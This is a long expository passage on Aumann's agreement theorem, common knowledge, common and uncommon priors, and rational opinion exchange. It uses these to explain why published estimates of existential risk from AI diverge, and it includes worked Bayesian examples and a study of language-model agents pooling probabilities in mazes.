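# Why rival estimates of catastrophic risk stay apart: Aumann's agreement theorem, common priors and the danger of AI

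## Aumann's theorem and the terms it uses

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability theory about when two rational people can hold different estimates of the same thing. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two such people must have the same estimate if they start from the same probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, both know that this is so, and so on without end. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and never shared it.

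Published estimates of the danger from AI show no such agreement. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) collects several values of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gives 99.99%. Elon Musk gives about 20%, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10–25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field and a Nobel laureate, gives 10–20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust and has put it below 0.01%. These people know roughly where the others stand. Since the theorem is proven, at least one of its conditions must fail for them.

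### Probabilities and evidence

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. A posterior is the probability that results when the person updates the prior on that evidence by Bayes' rule. Bonanno (2015), in a textbook of game theory, gives a medical example. In a certain age group 4% of men have a chronic inflammation of the kidneys, 25% have lower-back pain, and among the men with the inflammation 85% have the pain. A man of that age comes to a doctor with back pain. The doctor's prior for the inflammation is 4%, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

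P(inflammation given pain) = P(pain given inflammation) × P(inflammation) / P(pain) = 0.85 × 0.04 / 0.25 = 13.6%.

Counting men gives the same answer. Of 2,500 such men, 100 have the inflammation, and 85 of those have back pain. Another 540 have back pain for some other reason. The patient is one of these 625 men with back pain, so the probability that he has the inflammation is 85 in 625, or 13.6%.

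The same calculation is often easier in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The doctor's prior odds are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Back pain occurs in 85% of the men with the inflammation and 22.5% of the men without it (540 out of 2,400), so its likelihood ratio is about 3.8. To update, the doctor multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which gives odds of roughly 3.8 to 24, or a probability of 13.6% as before.

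Odds also show more fairly how far apart two estimates are. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of only three would move someone from the bottom of Amodei's range to the top. Moving from 0.01% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1,100. Moving from 0.01% to 99.99%, roughly from LeCun's estimate to Yampolskiy's, takes one of about a hundred million. If the two men had the same prior and had both updated correctly, Yampolskiy's evidence would have to favour doom about a hundred million times more strongly than LeCun's. It is hard to think of evidence that strong that one of them could have seen and the other missed.

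### What people know, and what they know about each other

Aumann's framework begins with a list of states, each a full description of one way the relevant facts might be. An event is the set of states in which some claim is true. Each person has an information partition, which divides the states into cells. The person learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart.

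In another of Bonanno's examples, a doctor has narrowed the cause of a patient's symptoms to five possibilities: a bacterial infection, a viral infection, a drug allergy, a food allergy, or something in the environment. A positive lab test leaves only the two infections, and a negative one leaves only the other three causes. The doctor's partition is therefore {bacterial, viral} and {drug, food, environment}. The doctor knows an event if the cell containing the true cause lies wholly inside that event. After a positive test, the doctor knows that the cause is either an infection or environmental, because both remaining causes make this true. If the cause is environmental, the claim is still true, but the doctor does not know it, because the negative test does not rule out the allergies.

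Given a prior over the states, the posterior for an event in each cell is the share of the cell's probability that falls inside the event. If the five causes were equally likely initially, a doctor who sees a negative test result would give some kind of allergy a probability of two thirds.

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late, while each supposes that nobody else has heard. The instructor's lateness is mutual knowledge at that point, and it becomes common knowledge when one student says aloud that the instructor will be late again.

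The upper layers can affect what people are able to work out, as a puzzle in the same encyclopedia entry suggests. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published another version of it in 1953. Some friends are eating spareribs at a picnic, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see her own face, but each messy diner can see the other, so everybody already knows that there is at least one messy face. The cook now announces this fact and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. At the second, both messy diners reach for a napkin. Each has reasoned that, if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce anywhere and would have wiped at the first ring. The diners learned nothing new about faces from the announcement itself, but each messy diner learned that the other knew there was at least one messy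 face. Without that knowledge, neither could have worked out the state of her own face.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) describes a quicker way to find what is common knowledge than working through the layers one at a time. The method places two people's partitions in rows, one above the other, and an ant on the true state. The ant may walk anywhere inside a cell, and at any state it may cross from one person's row to the other's. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every state the ant can reach. Each crossing corresponds to one more "she thinks that he thinks".

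Liang's example has six states. The first person's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, and the second person's are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Take the event {3, 4, 5, 6} and let the true state be 4. Both people know the event, because {4, 5} and {3, 4} both lie inside it. But the second person thinks the state might be 3, and at 3 the first person could not rule out 1 or 2, which are outside the event. So the second person does not know that the first knows the event. The event is therefore mutual knowledge at state 4 but not common knowledge. The only common knowledge there is that the state is not 6.

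The idea of common knowledge predates Aumann's 1976 paper. Morris Friedell treated it mathematically in a 1967 report, and the philosopher David Lewis analysed it in his 1969 book *Convention*. Aumann independently defined it in terms of partitions, and economists adopted his definition.

### The theorem and its proof

Aumann's theorem applies to two people who have the same prior. If, at the true state, it is common knowledge between them that the first gives some event A the posterior q₁ and the second gives it the posterior q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

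Neither person has to show the other any evidence. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib (2015) reprinted, explain that someone's opinion is a good enough summary of everything that person knows to remove any difference that comes from information alone.

For the proof, let M be the set of states that the ant can reach from the true state. Once the ant enters a cell of either person's partition, it can reach every state in that cell. M therefore consists of complete cells of the first person's partition, and also of complete cells of the second person's.

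It is common knowledge that the first person's posterior is q₁. The posterior must therefore be q₁ at every state in M, and so in every one of the first person's cells there, including the cells that this person knows to be ruled out. Pick any such cell and call it C. A posterior is a share of a cell's probability, so

P(A and C) / P(C) = q₁, which is the same as P(A and C) = q₁ × P(C).

Each of the first person's cells in M gives one such equation. The cells do not overlap and together they fill M, so adding the equations gives P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M). Dividing both sides by P(M) gives q₁ = P(A and M) / P(M), so the first person's posterior is the probability of A given M.

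The same argument applies to the second person, whose cells also fill M. So q₂ is also the probability of A given M, and the two numbers are equal.

To illustrate the reasoning, suppose a pollster divides a town's voters by postcode and finds that 40% support the mayor in every postcode. Then 40% of all the town's voters support the mayor. A second pollster divides the same voters by age and reports 30% support in every age group, which would mean that 30% of all the town's voters support the mayor. The two reports cannot both be right, however the pollsters divided the voters.

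Each of the theorem's assumptions has a counterpart in the polling example. The pollsters count the same voters, just as a common prior means that both sums use the same P. They work out percentages correctly, which corresponds to using Bayes' rule. Each pollster also finds the same figure in every one of their groups, which corresponds to common knowledge of the posteriors. If the first pollster had found 40% in one postcode and 10% in the next, you couldn't infer the town's figure from either postcode's.

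The theorem also implicitly assumes that each person knows how the other's information is partitioned. Liang argues that this assumption restricts the theorem little. If the first doctor on a case is unsure whether a colleague has seen the lab test, each cause of illness can be listed as two states, one in which the colleague has seen the test and one in which the colleague has not. Uncertainty about what another person can tell apart then becomes ordinary uncertainty about the state.

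### Knowing the other's estimate is not enough

Aumann's own example makes plain how much depends on common knowledge. There are four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. The first person's partition is {α, β} and {γ, δ}. The second person's is {α, β, γ} and {δ}. The event in question is {α, δ}, and the true state is α. (Liang uses the same example with numbers for the states, and with the second of them as the true one.)

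| State | First person's cell | First person's posterior | Second person's cell | Second person's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (true) | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| β | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| γ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| δ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {δ} | 1 |

At α, the first person cannot tell α from β. Only α is in the event, so the first person's posterior is 1/2. The second person cannot tell α, β and γ apart, and only α is in the event, so the second person's posterior is 1/3.

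Each also knows the other's posterior. The first person knows that the state is α or β, and the second person's posterior is 1/3 in both. The second person knows that the state is α, β or γ, and the first person's posterior is 1/2 in all three. So two people can have the same prior and apply Bayes' rule perfectly, yet hold different estimates and know that they do.

The example is consistent with the theorem because the second person's figure is not common knowledge. As far as the second person knows, the state could be γ. At γ the first person would be unable to rule out δ, and at δ the second person's posterior would be 1. The second person therefore does not know that the first person knows the figure of 1/3. In the ant's terms, every state can be reached from α, and the second person's posterior varies across the four states. The first person's posterior is 1/2 in every state, which equals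 the probability of the event over all four states, as the proof requires. If the two stated their figures aloud in turn, they would come to agree.

This route to disagreement can explain much larger gaps than 1/2 against 1/3. Suppose the four states are replaced with 99 pairs of equally likely states, where one member of every pair is in the event. The first person learns only which pair contains the true state, so their posterior is always 1/2. One of the second person's cells contains both members of the first pair and, from each of the other 98 pairs, only the member outside the event. That cell has 100 states, one of them in the event, so the posterior there is 1/100. The second person's other cell holds the remaining 98 states, all of them in the event. If the true state is in the first pair, the first person's posterior is 50% and the second person's is 1%, even though they share a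 prior and each knows the other's posterior.

### What has to fail when people disagree

The theorem applies to two people who publish estimates only if they share a prior, update correctly, believe each other's statements, have common knowledge of each other's estimates, and are answering the same well-defined question. If any of these conditions fails, they can keep disagreeing.

The requirement that people answer the same question is probably the easiest of the five to overlook for AI. Axios notes that some people who speak of doom mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A second Axios article, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), gives Hinton's 10–20% as a probability of human extinction and Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*,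 quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks it more than 10% likely that AI kills all humans within a decade. One person could hold all three views without contradiction. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* notes that the figures it compiles differ in time horizon, in what they are conditional on and in how they define doom. Still, LeCun and Yampolskiy seem likely to disagree under any definition.

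Aumann's theorem is about what people believe, and a published number is only evidence of that, so it matters whether readers trust the person who gives it. The diners at the picnic can work out that they need a napkin because the cook is telling the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* spells out this condition. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's statement for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, since it came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A reader who takes it for marketing learns very little about what Hubinger thinks, and so has no reason to change their own estimate.

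Common knowledge of the estimates is a demanding condition as well. Liang describes a game, devised by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which one player's computer sends the other's a message and the two computers then take turns confirming what they receive, with a small chance at each step that the message is lost. However many messages get through, whoever sent the last one cannot know that it arrived, so the content of the first message never becomes common knowledge. In equilibrium the players behave as cautiously after a hundred confirmations as after none. An estimate in a newspaper that both sides read openly comes close to common knowledge, but a secret estimate that one government has stolen from another without the other noticing does not.

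The theorem also requires common knowledge that both people update their beliefs correctly. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each can attribute the disagreement to the other's updating incorrectly. Published estimates of AI risk may not even be posteriors in the technical sense. Hinton, whose estimate of 10–20% is among the most quoted, told CNN that anybody giving such a probability is making a wild guess from gut feeling.

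The remaining term is the common prior. Bonanno calls people who share one "like-minded", meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, and shows that arithmetic can check whether a set of opinions could have come from a single prior. Suppose there are three states, a, b and c. One person cannot tell b from c and thinks them equally likely. Another cannot tell a from b and thinks them equally likely. A third cannot tell a from c and thinks a three times as likely as c. A shared prior would have to make all three states equally likely and also make a three times as likely as c, which is impossible, so differences in information alone could not explain their opinions.

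Aumann took the case for common priors from the game theorist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi held that people's probabilities should differ only if their information differs. People who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities.

Aumann saw that the theorem could be used to argue against this doctrine. Some people respect each other's opinions, know what those opinions are, and still disagree. If common priors make that impossible, perhaps their priors differ. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because a person can respect someone's intelligence and still suspect that systematic biases, rather than mistakes in arithmetic, lead them from the evidence to the wrong posterior. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were then documenting biases of this kind. When people suspect each other of bias, correct updating is not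 common knowledge, so they can disagree even with common priors.

The reply is logically sound, but it makes the doctrine very hard to test, because any stubborn disagreement could come from different priors or from suspicion of bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes both explanations. Blaming a failure of common knowledge can seem ad hoc when two people have talked a matter through, and the main argument for common priors, that only information should make probabilities differ, comes close to restating Harsanyi's doctrine.

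Some people fit neither description. Gowers (2026), a mathematician, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he had long worried more about climate change than about AI. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, but he did not attribute this to their being biased or having a different starting point. He noted that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate, accepted a seat on the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, and decided it was time to think about the question. Nobody can be in that position in Aumann's framework, which assumes that everyone has already drawn every conclusion their information allows.

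## The view that honest exchange should end disagreement

Aumann's theorem applies to people whose estimates are already common knowledge. It doesn't explain how two people who start with different estimates could reach that point. Within a few years, economists showed that if two people with a common prior take turns stating their estimates, and each updates on what the other has said, they end up with the same estimate. Some economists have concluded from this that people who knowingly go on disagreeing are mostly not honest seekers of the truth.

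### How taking turns leads to agreement

In Aumann's four-state example, the first person's estimate at the true state, α, is 1/2 and the second person's is 1/3. The two then tell each other their estimates in turn.

1. The first person says 1/2. The second person learns nothing, because the first person would have said 1/2 in any of the four states.
2. The second person says 1/3. This rules out δ, where the second person would have said 1.
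3. The first person says 1/2 again. With δ out of the question, a first person at γ would have known that the event was false and said 0, so this rules out γ.
4. The second person is left with α and β, and says 1/2.

The first person said the same number twice, and it was the repetition that changed the second person's mind.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, revisit their 1982 result that every such exchange ends in agreement after finitely many steps if the number of possible states is finite. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) explains why in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. A statement that the listener could not have predicted rules out some states and so splits a cell of the listener's partition. Neither person forgets anything, so split cells never rejoin, and a finite set can be split only finitely many times. Once no statement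 splits a cell, the estimates are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, give a bound on the number of rounds, strengthening an earlier theorem by Geanakoplos. If the two people's evidence can come in M possible combinations, neither changes their estimate more than M times, and both estimates stop changing within 2M rounds. That can still be a very long time, since M is about a million if each person has learned the answers to ten yes-or-no questions.

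People who will eventually agree can also seem deadlocked. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, there is a case in which two people each repeat a different estimate for n turns and then suddenly agree. Their 2023 paper shows that any finite sequence of stated estimates, however erratic, could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior, unless someone claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one of their examples, two people say 1/4 twice each and then both jump to 3/4. So even if two rivals restate the same numbers for years, that does not prove that either is irrational.

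### Two governments and one AI system

Suppose two governments are assessing the same AI system. Both start with a 10% prior that it is dangerous. Each runs a test that raises an alarm 80% of the time if the system is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. The two results are independent given whether the system is dangerous. Government A sees an alarm and Government B does not.

An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so Government A's odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so Government B's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:36, a probability of 2.7%. Their estimates now differ by a factor of eleven, though neither government has made a mistake.

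The two governments then tell each other their estimates. Only an alarm could have moved Government A from 10% to 31%, so Government B can work out A's test result without seeing a report of it. B multiplies its odds by 4, which returns them to 1 to 9. A works out that B saw no alarm and multiplies its own odds by 1/4, which also gives 1 to 9, so both governments now put the risk at 10%.

| A's test | B's test | A's first estimate | B's first estimate | Both, after the exchange |
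|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 31% | 31% | 64% |
| Alarm | No alarm | 31% | 2.7% | 10% |
| No alarm | Alarm | 2.7% | 31% | 10% |
| No alarm | No alarm | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Pooling the evidence is different from averaging the estimates. The average of 31% and 2.7% is about 17%, but the combined evidence supports 10%. If both tests raise an alarm, both governments estimate 31% before they talk and 64% afterwards.

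In the example, unlike in real arguments, the average reply that each government should expect from the other equals its own estimate. When Government A has announced its 31% and is waiting for B's reply, A sees a 38% chance that B's test raised an alarm too, in which case B will say 64%, and a 62% chance that it did not, in which case B will say 10%. The average of these replies, weighted by their chances, is 31%. The same holds for any two people with a common prior. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines Bob giving useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice answering that she would say 90%. If they have a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, not 10% or 15%.

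In real disagreements, people can usually predict, correctly, that their opponent will not switch sides. One such conversation proves little, since any sequence of estimates could be rational, but under a common prior these conversations should not be the norm.

### How much they need to say

Aaronson proved that two people with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages of two bits each. This bound does not depend on how much they know. He had at first suspected that honest, rational people fail to agree because the necessary conversation would be absurdly long, but the proof showed that it would not be.

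In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) quantify the result. After exchanging about a thousand bits, or about one sentence of ordinary text, two such people have less than a 10% chance of differing by more than 10 percentage points. After about a million bits, or a short book, they have less than a 1% chance of differing by more than one point. Governments that have held talks for years have exchanged far more than a million bits.

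Working out what to say is harder. Aaronson also designed a procedure for people with limited computing power, but the time it takes grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, where ε is the largest gap allowed between their estimates. For agreement within 10 percentage points, 1/ε⁶ is a million. He concedes that the procedure is not practical, though he expects that others can improve it. He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that attention should return to where different priors come from. His conclusion is convincing about the length of the conversation but less so about the computation it requires.

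### When people are only fairly sure of each other's estimates

Common knowledge requires certainty at every level, which people rarely have. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describe a weaker condition. Someone p-believes a claim if they give it a probability of at least p, and the claim is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone does, and so on. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, with a later refinement by Zvika Neeman, proved that if two people with a common prior have common p-belief of their estimates, those estimates differ by at most 1 − p. When p is 1, the estimates must be equal, which is Aumann's theorem.

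With p at 95%, the two governments' estimates could differ by at most 5 percentage points. Their actual estimates, 31% and 2.7%, are 28 points apart, so they could be common p-belief only if p were about 72% or lower. For Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's 0.01%, p could be no higher than 0.02%. If the two men have a common prior, uncertainty about each other's real views could explain their gap only if that uncertainty were almost total.

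For small risks, however, both this bound and Aaronson's are much weaker than they look, because they limit the gap between estimates in percentage points. Estimates of 1% and 0.01% are less than one point apart, so they are compatible with common p-belief at p = 99%. But the first is a hundred times the second, and a government that believed the higher estimate would have good reason to spend much more on prevention.

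### Cowen and Hanson's case against honest disagreement

Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement honest if the participants respect each other's relevant abilities and consider each other's stated opinions to be sincere best estimates of the truth. They argue that most lasting disagreements are not honest in this sense.

Cowen and Hanson first show that Aumann's theorem depends on the common prior but hardly depends on his other strict assumptions. For John and Mary, who are arguing about the age of a car, it is enough to have common knowledge that John's estimate is at least as high as Mary's, even if neither knows the other's exact figure. They can also be biased, provided that each has a "rational core" that corrects for the biases. Cowen and Hanson compare this to a company with many irrational employees and a sensible chief executive, who treats what the staff say as data and adjusts for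 their slant before making any official statement. Two companies run this way would not knowingly disagree.

Cowen and Hanson ask which differences in priors people approve of, rather than which are rational, and look for the answer in what people criticise. People complain about a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a manager who assigns himself the important sales presentation. They usually accept that the judge believes what he says, but object that he believes it because it suits him. Yet people also hold beliefs about themselves that suit them. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field.

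People can disagree indefinitely if their priors favour their own reasoning before they have any evidence about who reasons better. Mood, or how they first heard about a topic, pushes them towards one view, which they then trust over other people's. Cowen and Hanson call these disagreements dishonest because people condemn such priors in others while holding them themselves. Dishonesty in this sense is mostly self-deception and does not require lying.

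Cowen and Hanson also roughly estimate how many honest truth-seekers there could be. They suppose that one academic in ten thousand is an honest truth-seeker who follows the theory, and that each of the world's two million academics has a thousand conversations long enough for two truth-seekers to recognise each other. About ten pairs of academics should then no longer disagree about anything on which self-flattery could affect their opinions. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart perhaps from cult-like relationships.

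This is weak evidence, since two academics who had stopped disagreeing would have little reason to announce it, and Cowen and Hanson admit that the matter is difficult to measure. Their better argument is that some academics know the theory, accept that disagreement is irrational, and still disagree, even with each other. Ignorance of the theory cannot explain this. The cause could be self-deception, but it could also be that their priors differ and that there is nothing wrong with this.

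Even readers who accept the argument will find it hard to apply. They cannot agree with everyone, because other people disagree among themselves, and Cowen and Hanson point out that there are many ways to define a middle position. For example, the average of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, but multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives a probability of about 0.3%.

### Hanson's argument about where priors come from

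Someone accused of disagreeing dishonestly can reply that they have a different prior. Hanson (2006) tries to make this reply harder to defend in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*.

People care what caused their priors. If you learned that your conviction that fleas sing came only from an experimenter altering your brain, you would probably want to give it up. Standard models can't represent this kind of reasoning because they treat everyone's prior as common knowledge, so nobody in them can wonder which prior they might have had instead. Hanson therefore adds a pre-prior, a probability distribution over both the state of the world and who has which prior. It represents what someone would believe if they did not yet know which prior they would get.

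He then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality. If Ann updates her pre-prior on the fact that she has the prior P and Ben has the prior P′, the result should be P. For any event E,

q(E given that Ann has P and Ben has P′) = P(E),

where q is Ann's pre-prior. By the same condition,

q(E given that Ann has P′ and Ben has P) = P′(E).

Suppose Ann thinks that swapping the two priors would not have changed how likely E was. Then the left-hand sides of the two equations are equal, so P(E) = P′(E), which means Ann and Ben assign E the same prior probability. The argument requires only that Ann's beliefs be consistent with one another, and it doesn't use Ben's pre-prior.

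Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have seen the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and who attribute their disagreement to different priors. If they are pre-rational, neither can believe that they might just as easily have had the other's prior. Each has to think that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only if a finite universe really were more likely, and that the other's prior was not linked to the facts in this way. That is hard to reconcile with what people know about heredity. If there is a gene for optimism, chance decides whether you or your sister inherits it, regardless of the size of the universe. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarises what each astronomer would have to believe as "my prior had special origins".

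Under this argument, people can have different priors, but only if they also hold certain beliefs about how those priors arose. Officials in two countries might attribute their different priors about AI to their national cultures. To be pre-rational, each group would have to believe that its own culture's influence on its prior was related to how dangerous AI actually is, and that the other culture's influence was not. Some officials may well believe this, but they would then have to defend it as a further claim.

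### Objections to pre-rationality

Wei Dai, who has written about rationality and decision theory, objected to Hanson's condition of pre-rationality with an example that the AI safety researcher Abram Demski retells in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will start out believing that coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to think that heads is more likely on later tosses if the programmer's coin fell one way than if it fell the other. But the robot may know that the programmer's toss has no effect on other coins, so it can obey every law of probability and still fail the condition. Wei Dai took the condition to imply that whatever process created you was itself rational, which is often implausible.

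Hanson replied that he did not think pre-rationality had much to do with a rational creator. He saw it as taking account of what you know about how you came to be. Demski reads the paper similarly. Someone who learns that their optimism is a genetic accident should adjust towards the average for the species, and only then expect to be pre-rational. Demski shares the intuition that something is wrong with the robot. If cosmic rays occasionally altered a robot's beliefs, a well-designed robot would repair the damage when it found evidence of the change.

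Wei Dai also complained that Hanson gives no instructions for becoming pre-rational. With coins, the obvious belief to fall back on is that heads and tails are equally likely, but there is no equivalent for the danger of AI. Hanson replied that rationality is too hard a subject for anyone to produce a complete method at once, and that he had only tried to contribute one more constraint. Demski thought this missed part of the complaint, which was about a particular robot with otherwise faultless beliefs, but accepted that the first paper on an idea need not include a full theory.

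Demski's own, more basic doubt is that real people do not have pre-priors. Hanson constructs them to state his condition, and it is unclear why someone who has never had a pre-prior should accept a rule about them.

The objections don't affect Hanson's mathematics, which follows almost immediately from the condition. They show that the condition is an additional requirement beyond Bayes' rule, so a person can reject it without contradicting themselves. Economists such as Stephen Morris had already defended different priors on other grounds. But anyone who rejects the condition must be willing to keep a belief that they know came from a coin toss.

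### Agreement without accuracy

Even if exchanging estimates leads to agreement, the agreed estimate may be a poor one. In the two-government example it was as good as possible, because each government would also have concluded 10% from reading both test reports. Mossel and Tamuz prove that this always happens when the pieces of evidence are independent in the way the two tests were. They assume a prior of 50%, but the proof works the same way for any shared prior.

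With a different kind of evidence, the governments can agree without learning anything from each other. Suppose an AI system is dangerous if and only if two of its components differ in type. Each component is equally likely to be type 0 or type 1, and there is a 10% chance that they differ. Government A inspects one component and Government B inspects the other. Whichever type each government finds, the chance that the other component differs is still 10%, so both estimates stay at 10%. The governments agree immediately, and repeating their estimates tells neither of them what the other found. If they had told each other which types they had found, they would have known for certain whether the system was dangerous.

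This is a simplified version of an example from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), in which Frongillo and colleagues study when agreement can be trusted. The answer depends on whether the pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning roughly that each adds less if you already have the other. Two reports that largely overlap are substitutes. The types of the two components are the opposite, since each is useless alone and together they settle the question. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) summarises the result, when people whose evidence meets a particular version of this condition are close to agreement, they are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything they know. A weaker version of the condition is not enough. Evidence about AI may often fail to meet the required condition. Knowing what a system can do, for example, is probably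 worth more to someone who also knows how well its owners guard it.

Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, found cases in which agreement is almost worthless. In one version, two agents each receive a random number from 0 to 99 and have to name the last two digits of the sum. They earn a reward for a correct answer, and a very slightly larger one if the correct answer is 00. Each agent's own number leaves all hundred answers equally likely, so both prefer 00 for the bonus. They agree at once and never have a reason to change their minds, yet they are right only one time in a hundred. If they had told each other their numbers, they would have been right every time.

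Agents can also agree quickly and later disagree again. In another of their examples, two agents each have a number, and they have to decide whether the numbers are equal or adjacent. If they exchange only their best guesses, they will usually agree straight away that the numbers are different, but a later round can overturn this. The number of rounds needed for lasting agreement grows in proportion to the range of possible numbers. They could have settled the question immediately by each saying whether their number was odd or even. The example is consistent with Aaronson's result, which limits how long agents take to reach agreement but does not guarantee that the agreement lasts.

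Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of exchange on AI agents in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. They gave each of two agents a map of the same small maze with half the squares hidden, and had them choose moves after several rounds of messages. Some pairs told each other only which move they preferred, while others gave a probability for each move. The researchers measured how often the agents solved the maze, not whether their estimates converged, so this is at most an indirect test of the theory. Of the four OpenAI models they used, all older than the current flagships, only GPT-4.1-mini did better when sharing probabilities than when sharing preferred moves alone, and only slightly.

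The researchers then used a small program to correct the probabilities, so that moves given a 70% probability would be right about 70% of the time. After four rounds, every model's average success rate was at least double what it was with the uncorrected probabilities. With GPT-5.4-nano, however, a crude rule against moving up or left, which was rarely correct in these mazes, worked about as well. Sending more information did not help. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full written answers, they solved almost none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of them when it saw the whole map.

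## The view that rational people may start from different priors

Honest exchange is certain to lead people to agree only if they have a common prior. Without one, two people can be sincere, update perfectly, know each other's estimates and still disagree. Some economists see nothing irrational in this, because they think rationality limits how people change their beliefs but puts few limits on the beliefs they start with.

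### Probabilities and tastes

Economists mostly take their theory of choice under uncertainty from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. Savage laid down rules for a person's choices. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. He proved that anyone who obeys all the rules behaves as if they gave each outcome a number for how much they want it (its utility), gave each state of the world a probability, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility.

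The rules of rationality apply to one person at a time, so two people can obey them all and still want different things or assign different probabilities to the same event. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted differences in what people want but not in their probabilities, when Savage derives utilities and probabilities in the same way, separately for each person.

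A common objection to allowing different priors is that an economist who may give each person any prior can explain almost anything. Other critics prefer to treat apparent differences in priors as mistakes in handling information, or as unusual tastes. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, follows Morris in calling these reasons pragmatic, and finds them arbitrary. Economists already let people's tastes differ in whatever way a model needs, which is no less ad hoc than letting their priors differ.

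Even when priors differ, they constrain how much two people can disagree. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, shows how to calculate a particular pair of priors, one for each person, from their current beliefs. If their estimates of a claim are common knowledge, the estimates must differ by the same amount as these two priors do on that claim. When the two priors are the same, the estimates must be equal, which is Aumann's theorem.

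Harsanyi made the more ambitious argument that rational people with the same information have no reason to disagree. He proposed criteria for choosing the right prior, including simplicity and the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. But the principle gives different answers depending on how someone lists the possibilities. It gives an AI system a 50% chance of being dangerous if the list is "dangerous" and "safe", but a 33% chance if the list is "dangerous", "safe and useful" and "safe and useless".

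Hédoin adds that people may have different priors even about a lottery, because they may disagree on whether it is fair. A common prior is harder still to justify for social events. Ann's best estimate of what Bob will do depends on Bob's own beliefs, so even if she accepts Harsanyi's criteria, she should use them to predict Bob only if she thinks he accepts them too. Part of the danger from AI raises the same problem, because it depends on what rival companies and governments decide to do.

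Morris's comparison with tastes shows that Savage's rules permit different priors, but not that every prior is reasonable. Someone who starts out 99% sure that fleas sing breaks none of the rules, yet most people would still want to criticise that person. Saying that one government's prior about AI is better than another's requires a standard beyond the rules, and nobody has found one that everyone accepts.

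### A starting point that nobody remembers

The economist Faruk Gul raised a different difficulty in 1998 when he asked what a common prior is supposed to be. His comment later appeared in a collection as *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023).

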